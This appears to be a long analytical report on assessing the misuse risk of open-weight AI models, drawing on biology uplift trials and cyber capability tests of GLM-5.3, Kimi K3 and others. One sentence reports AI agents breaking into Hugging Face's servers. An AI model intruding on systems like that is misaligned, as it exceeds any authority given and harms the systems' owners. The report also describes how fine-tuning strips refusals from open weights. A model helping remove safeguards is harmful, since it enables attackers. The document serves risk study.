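Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five in the control group and four in the group with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the control rate or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

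Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, many more than did. At the control group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. It is a much better trial than Meta's, but its main null finding has the same weakness, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

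The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, the effect still needs to be confirmed in another trial.

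An effect of 1.4 on each task could compound. If the gains were independent, three successive steps would multiply the overall chance of success by about 2.7 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). The trial showed no sign of this, as the same analysis produced a ratio of only 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The model group's lead was clearer in partial progress than in completed tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached the step. The model group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. In a longer trial, the model group might have completed more tasks than the control group, or both groups might have failed at the remaining steps.

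Hong and colleagues reported their trial far more openly than Meta reported its own. They publicly registered the main outcome before participants started, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum partly funded the trial, and staff from Meta, OpenAI and other developers helped with design and operations, but the funders had no authority over the design.

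### Why the same models can give different answers

A model can supply whole answers to a set of questions for the user to copy, and it can write much of the text that judges score in a planning exercise. In a laboratory, it can only provide advice, and the person has to understand that advice, notice when it is wrong and carry it out. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach skills such as keeping cells uncontaminated better than text does.

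A simple calculation shows how this affects a trial. Suppose novices find the right instructions 50% of the time with the internet and 90% of the time with a model, but only one in ten can then carry them out:

- Written test: 50% succeed without the model and 90% with it.
- Laboratory: 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% succeed without the model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% with it.

The model multiplies the success rate by 1.8 both on the written test and in the laboratory. A trial with 75 people per group would almost certainly detect the improvement on the written test but would miss the one in the laboratory roughly three times in four. The same model, with the same ratio, can therefore produce a large effect on the written test and a null finding in the laboratory.

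Users also have to be able to get useful help from the model. In the laboratory trial, two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment is often easier to provide than a description. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but heavier use could still have helped, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Novices may also need more practice than four hours of training provides.

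A developer that can run only one trial has to choose between written tasks, which make uplift easier to detect, and laboratory work, which is more realistic but needs hundreds of participants if few of them succeed.

### Do benchmark scores predict help to people?

OpenAI relied on benchmarks to judge gpt-oss, but Zhang and colleagues found that a model's score does not reliably predict how well novices using it will do on the same questions. On a test of molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. On a test about human pathogens, both scored 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices using models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone.

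The link between benchmark scores and laboratory work is weaker. Hong and colleagues selected their models for strong scores on benchmarks that included ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and questions about assembling DNA. In planning the trial, they assumed that models would raise success at assembling DNA from 58.5% to 85.5%, the largest gain they assumed for any core task. Instead, the model group did slightly worse than the control group. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right items because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

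Biologists and experienced forecasters had also been far too optimistic, predicting that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. But the ratio between those predicted rates, about 2.3, is inside the trial's confidence interval, so they may have underestimated the difficulty of the work while correctly estimating how much models help.

Hong and colleagues suspect that the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results exists partly because novices have trouble recognising wrong answers. Benchmarks also lose their value for comparing models as scores near the maximum. Ho and Berg report that this has happened to most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

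The laboratory trial is mildly reassuring about gpt-oss. Its participants could use leading models including o3, which did better than the tuned gpt-oss at laboratory troubleshooting. If these models together gave novices only modest help, gpt-oss would probably not have given them much more. The trial ended 17 days after OpenAI released gpt-oss, too late to inform that decision. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk", the subject of OpenAI's study. They did not test purpose-trained models or experienced users, and better tools built around a model could make it more helpful.

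The results on written questions are harder to reconcile with the early null findings. Four of the eight task sets in Zhang and colleagues' trial come from the SecureBio tests on which the tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3, and o3 was one of the models participants used. A model at that level can therefore probably help novices a great deal with such questions, although OpenAI had placed o3 below High. The two findings are compatible only if meaningful help in creating a threat requires more than good written answers, which is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's definition.

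### Later trials in cybersecurity

Nobody appears to have repeated Meta's cyberattack trial in the same form, and its fixed order makes newer designs more useful. The closest later trials are RAND's trial for AISI and *Script Kiddie Uplift*, in which novices with AI assistance got significantly further than those with only the internet. Meta's null finding for novices may therefore not hold for newer models in hacking either.

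Hacking also lacks the manual stage that limits a biology novice, so a model that is better at hacking than its user can work alone, as Claude Code did in the tests by Sperisen and colleagues. A high score for a model working alone is therefore a more direct warning in cybersecurity than in biology.

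## How open-weight releases after gpt-oss were assessed

After gpt-oss, developers that assessed their own open-weight models mostly asked whether the new model was more dangerous than the open models already available. OpenAI had made this comparison for gpt-oss, and had also tested whether the model could reach a fixed danger level. Meta and the American start-up Thinking Machines relied mainly on the comparison. Chinese developers released the open models with the strongest hacking abilities, and government institutes, security firms and a competitor tested these models.

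### Meta's assessments after Llama 3

Meta had shared no results from its biological tests of Llama 4, but it published much more in September 2025 with Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model for programming. Meta ran chemical, biological and hacking tests on CWM and other open models and found CWM weaker than the others. It concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risks from what was already available. It rated the model "moderate", the lowest of three levels in its Frontier AI Framework, the risk policy it had adopted that February.

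Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI had assumed the opposite a few weeks earlier. Meta's reason is weak, because one expert can modify a model and share the result with everyone else. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models modified to remove their refusals.

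The omission also makes the comparison harder to interpret. OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss but not the competing models, so any lead it measured for gpt-oss was probably larger than the true one. Meta tuned neither CWM nor the competing models, so it underestimated what the release added if CWM would gain more from such training than they would, and overestimated it if CWM would gain less.

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it had derived from its larger, closed model Muse Spark. Meta's model card, which the software company Unsloth reproduces as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, explains that the model is too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under the company's current framework. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence". The card gives actual scores for biology, including three of the SecureBio tests that OpenAI had used for gpt-oss:

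| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was about level with open models of its size and weaker than larger ones, so it was unlikely to enable new threats. The scores mostly support this, except on ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory procedures. On that test, Muse Glimmer led the models of its size and came within two points of the much larger Kimi K3. Meta probably used the original multiple-choice questions, so these scores are not comparable with the 28% that the tuned gpt-oss got on OpenAI's harder version. The scores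 also don't reflect differences in hardware requirements. A compressed Muse Glimmer runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which fits in a home computer.

For hacking, Meta inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" for Muse Glimmer from the same rating of Muse Spark, a generally stronger model, rather than from tests of Muse Glimmer itself. This assumes that a model with less general ability also has less hacking ability, whatever further training it gets. That assumption was already doubtful by the end of the month, when the Chinese company Z.ai released a model whose hacking ability had grown sharply through further training alone.

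Meta refers readers to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for its methods. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta has also promised open weights for a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta justified releasing Muse Glimmer by pointing to a stronger model in the same family, an argument it could not use for Muse Spark 1.2.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

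Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July, describes how it assessed both. Because neither model was among the most capable, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It called finding no advance over those models "important but not sufficient" and also considered whether the new models might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, for example because they accept images and sound or are easy to customise.

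Thinking Machines' own tests had three parts. The first tested what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, including some in which the model could use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three, the company found results in line with those of other open-weight models.

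Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general violations of Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage by the model itself. Only FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, examined weapons and hacking, so the outside evidence on misuse uplift comes from one tester. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. Where the relevant question was safeguards, it reports that they found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

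In the last part of the assessment, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to other open models. From the full assessment, the company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open models.

Thinking Machines presents its fine-tuning as a way to bring out worst-case abilities, but it describes only one of the two kinds of training OpenAI used. It trained away refusals and does not mention training the models to be better at biology or hacking, although it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker and so had the tools for it. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) more modestly describes the modified versions as "refusal-suppressed" and intended to estimate latent capability.

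OpenAI's results suggest that the missing half might have changed little. Biology training had raised gpt-oss's scores by less than five points on each test, and hacking training had hardly helped. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released a month after Inkling, makes it risky to generalise from gpt-oss. Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from further training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai is a large developer and may have spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined. Even so, its result means that a model with its refusals removed can be far less dangerous than the worst model people could make by training the same weights further.

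### Scores that would let readers check

Thinking Machines published no weapons or hacking scores for either model, so readers cannot tell whether "in line with other open-weight models" means slightly below or slightly above the best rival, or how large a difference the company would have considered material. Meta's 2024 trial of attack plans had the same weakness.

The model cards do contain general test scores, which offer a rough check:

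| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 64.7% | 82.7% | 64% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 77.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual knowledge) | 43.9% | 20.6% | 38.1% | 57.0% |

GLM-5.2 did far better than both Inkling models on command-line tasks, which resemble hacking more than the other two tests do. DeepSeek V4 Pro was well ahead in factual knowledge, which probably matters more in biology. These results make the conclusion plausible, though general tests can miss a particular dangerous skill, as they soon did with GLM-5.3.

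Ease of use is harder to judge from the scores. Even the compressed Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the compressed smaller model needs 180 gigabytes and can run on a single data-centre chip, yet it did slightly better than Inkling on both coding tests. Inkling's coding ability was therefore available with less than a third of the memory. But this was not new, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, an existing open model about the size of Inkling-Small, had similar coding scores. Image and audio input were not new either. Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 had outscored Inkling on the main image test, but both Inkling models outscored Xiaomi's open model MiMo V2.5 on all three audio tests in Thinking Machines' tables, including one where Inkling got 57% and MiMo V2.5 got 30%.

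Thinking Machines mentions the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning gpt-oss to check content against a written policy. An attacker could already start from the original gpt-oss weights, so a version trained to classify content probably adds little risk.

### The Chinese releases and their testers

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined it three weeks later and noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for hacking or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Leading closed models were well ahead. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning known flaws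 in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten realistic exploit-development tasks. CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals in place, so the model's scores, like those in RAND's first trial, may understate what a modified version could do. Any understatement is probably small for exploit development, since the model did not refuse that kind of work.

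UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reaches a similar estimate using a different method. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute did not try to optimise the open models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. One long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

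Government testers published findings on Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

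Such a test can inform the developer's decision in a way that a later test cannot, but the two institutes had only four days between publication and the promised date. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited them to a few tests.

Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 more cautiously than GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model in August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, while giving selected security partners access. Z.ai also published its own hacking scores for the model, including 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, where it claimed first place ahead of leading closed models. In the model card, Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", but according to Axios, the company had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks.

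These scores describe and advertise what the model can do, but they do not estimate how much an attacker would gain. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusals remain in a downloaded copy, and users can remove them. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, nevertheless told Baptista and Chen that the release showed open-weight risk management in China becoming more sophisticated. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on an Italian website, dates the weights' release to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline.

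### GLM-5.3 and a competitor's tests

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found it almost as good at writing exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company restricts access to because of the danger of misuse. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 of Anthropic's private tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time. Mythos Preview succeeded 6% of the time and Kimi K3 0%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

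Neither gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos is statistically significant, but the two models may still differ. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 12.2% and Mythos scored 13.7%. Even if all 820 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos's lead would run from about −3 to +6 percentage points. At the upper end, Mythos would succeed about 50% more often than GLM-5.3.

In another test, Anthropic researchers working with GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser engine, which the model combined into a working attack. No comparable group searched without the model, so the test is evidence of capability but not of uplift. It is closer to real misuse than a benchmark is, because the flaws were new.

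Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models, and customers can switch to cheap open ones. Tom's Hardware speculates that such losses may explain some of the closed companies' hostility to open weights. This interest is a reason to look for confirmation from others, and there is some. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3.

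The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, more than any other open model the firm had tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical test. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found the older model strongest on short, self-contained tasks. Irregular is not a rival developer, but it has run tests for OpenAI.

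Outsiders have published far less about these models' biological abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and hacking tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

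### Many small steps

Wallace and colleagues had warned in the gpt-oss paper that releases which each add little to existing open models can together reach a dangerous level. Suppose each release may exceed the best open model so far by at most a small amount *d*. After *n* releases,

best open model ≤ starting level + *n* × *d*

and the right-hand side can grow without limit.

Measurement error can allow a larger improvement over existing open models than anyone intends. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If two models score around 30% and their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so it must reach about 12 points to be significant. A developer whose model was truly 10 points better than its best rival would find no significant difference about two-thirds of the time. Three such releases in a row would raise the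 best open score from the tuned gpt-oss's 28% to 58%, above the human baseline of 54%.

A strict version of the rule sets *d* to zero, so a new model may be no stronger than those already available. But if one developer ignores the rule and releases a stronger model, the rule then allows all the others to match it.

The past year looks more like this second pattern than like a series of small steps. In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1 on the hacking challenges in Cybench, and it scored 40%, against 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports. Open models then improved quickly on longer attacks:

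| Model release | Open-weight model | Result in simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, tuned for hacking | None of five networks completed without hints |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Step 11 of 32 on average |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Step 17 of 32 on average, one full success in ten attempts |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Three of 13 scenarios completed at least once |

Only the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results come from the same test. Some of the rise since gpt-oss may also reflect better testing. OpenAI used simple software around its model, while the government institutes let each attempt run to 100 million tokens (pieces of text). Neither factor explains the jump from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 within about a month.

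Companies that did not limit themselves to matching existing models took these large steps. CWM, Inkling and Muse Glimmer, the models whose developers argued from marginal risk, all stayed behind the best open models. They still benefited from the rise, because each new Chinese release made the comparison easier to pass, so in practice the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone who argues from marginal risk. Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, for example, already includes Kimi K3, whose weights were due from Moonshot two weeks earlier.

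The absolute level of cyber capability has also become worrying. Wallace and colleagues placed gpt-oss and every other open model of August 2025 well below OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity. A year later, GLM-5.3 can write complete exploits for the engine of a widely used browser. OpenAI's definition of High describes this kind of automation, so GLM-5.3 is a strong candidate for that level despite its low success rate.

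Joshua Saxe, who defended Meta's Llama 3 security tests in 2024, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the danger arrived earlier. He says criminals need help with many tasks at once, from scams to ransomware, and that a private model at GLM-5.2's level can already provide it. On that view, testing whether a model can complete a difficult attack by itself misses much of its value to attackers.

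Thinking Machines accepts part of the small-steps objection. It says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the most capable ones, and it plans to publish a framework with conditions for stopping a release. Until it does, people outside the company can't tell what result would have led it to withhold Inkling's weights.

### The defenders' answer

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders also gain from each step. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging lawmakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, they accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that openness helps people find and fix flaws.

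They have at least one good example. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that month, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. A company with closed models could solve this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview, but the company would then decide who counts as a defender.

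Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Neither side has measured the net effect. A human uplift trial could be adapted to measure it by having some participants attack a system and others defend it, each with and without the model.

If open models match closed ones after four to seven months, defenders with early access to closed models have about that long to fix the flaws they find with those models, which is less time than they had in 2025. Thinking Machines proposes to lengthen this period by releasing models in stages, first to vetted defenders, then to the public through a monitored service, and only then as weights. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 followed this pattern, though that is not long for anyone who has to update old systems.

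Tom's Hardware estimates that generating 100 million tokens with GLM-5.3 on rented chips would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, which puts it beyond an amateur. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a seven-figure budget, could easily afford that. The estimate also assumes that the chips produce a single stream of text. Such systems usually handle many requests at once, which makes each token much cheaper. An attacker may not even need a private copy, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests.

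The companies' argument is weaker for biology than for hacking. When a model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can use the finding to repair it, and the fix can reach millions of computers within days. Instructions for producing a pathogen do not provide a remedy in this way, and vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare, so an attacker could act first. Thinking Machines hopes that removing specialised knowledge from the training data will help in biology, because much of the field rests on particular findings that a model cannot easily work out for itself. It calls this an open research question. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini is a reason for caution, because reducing the biology data made no noticeable difference.
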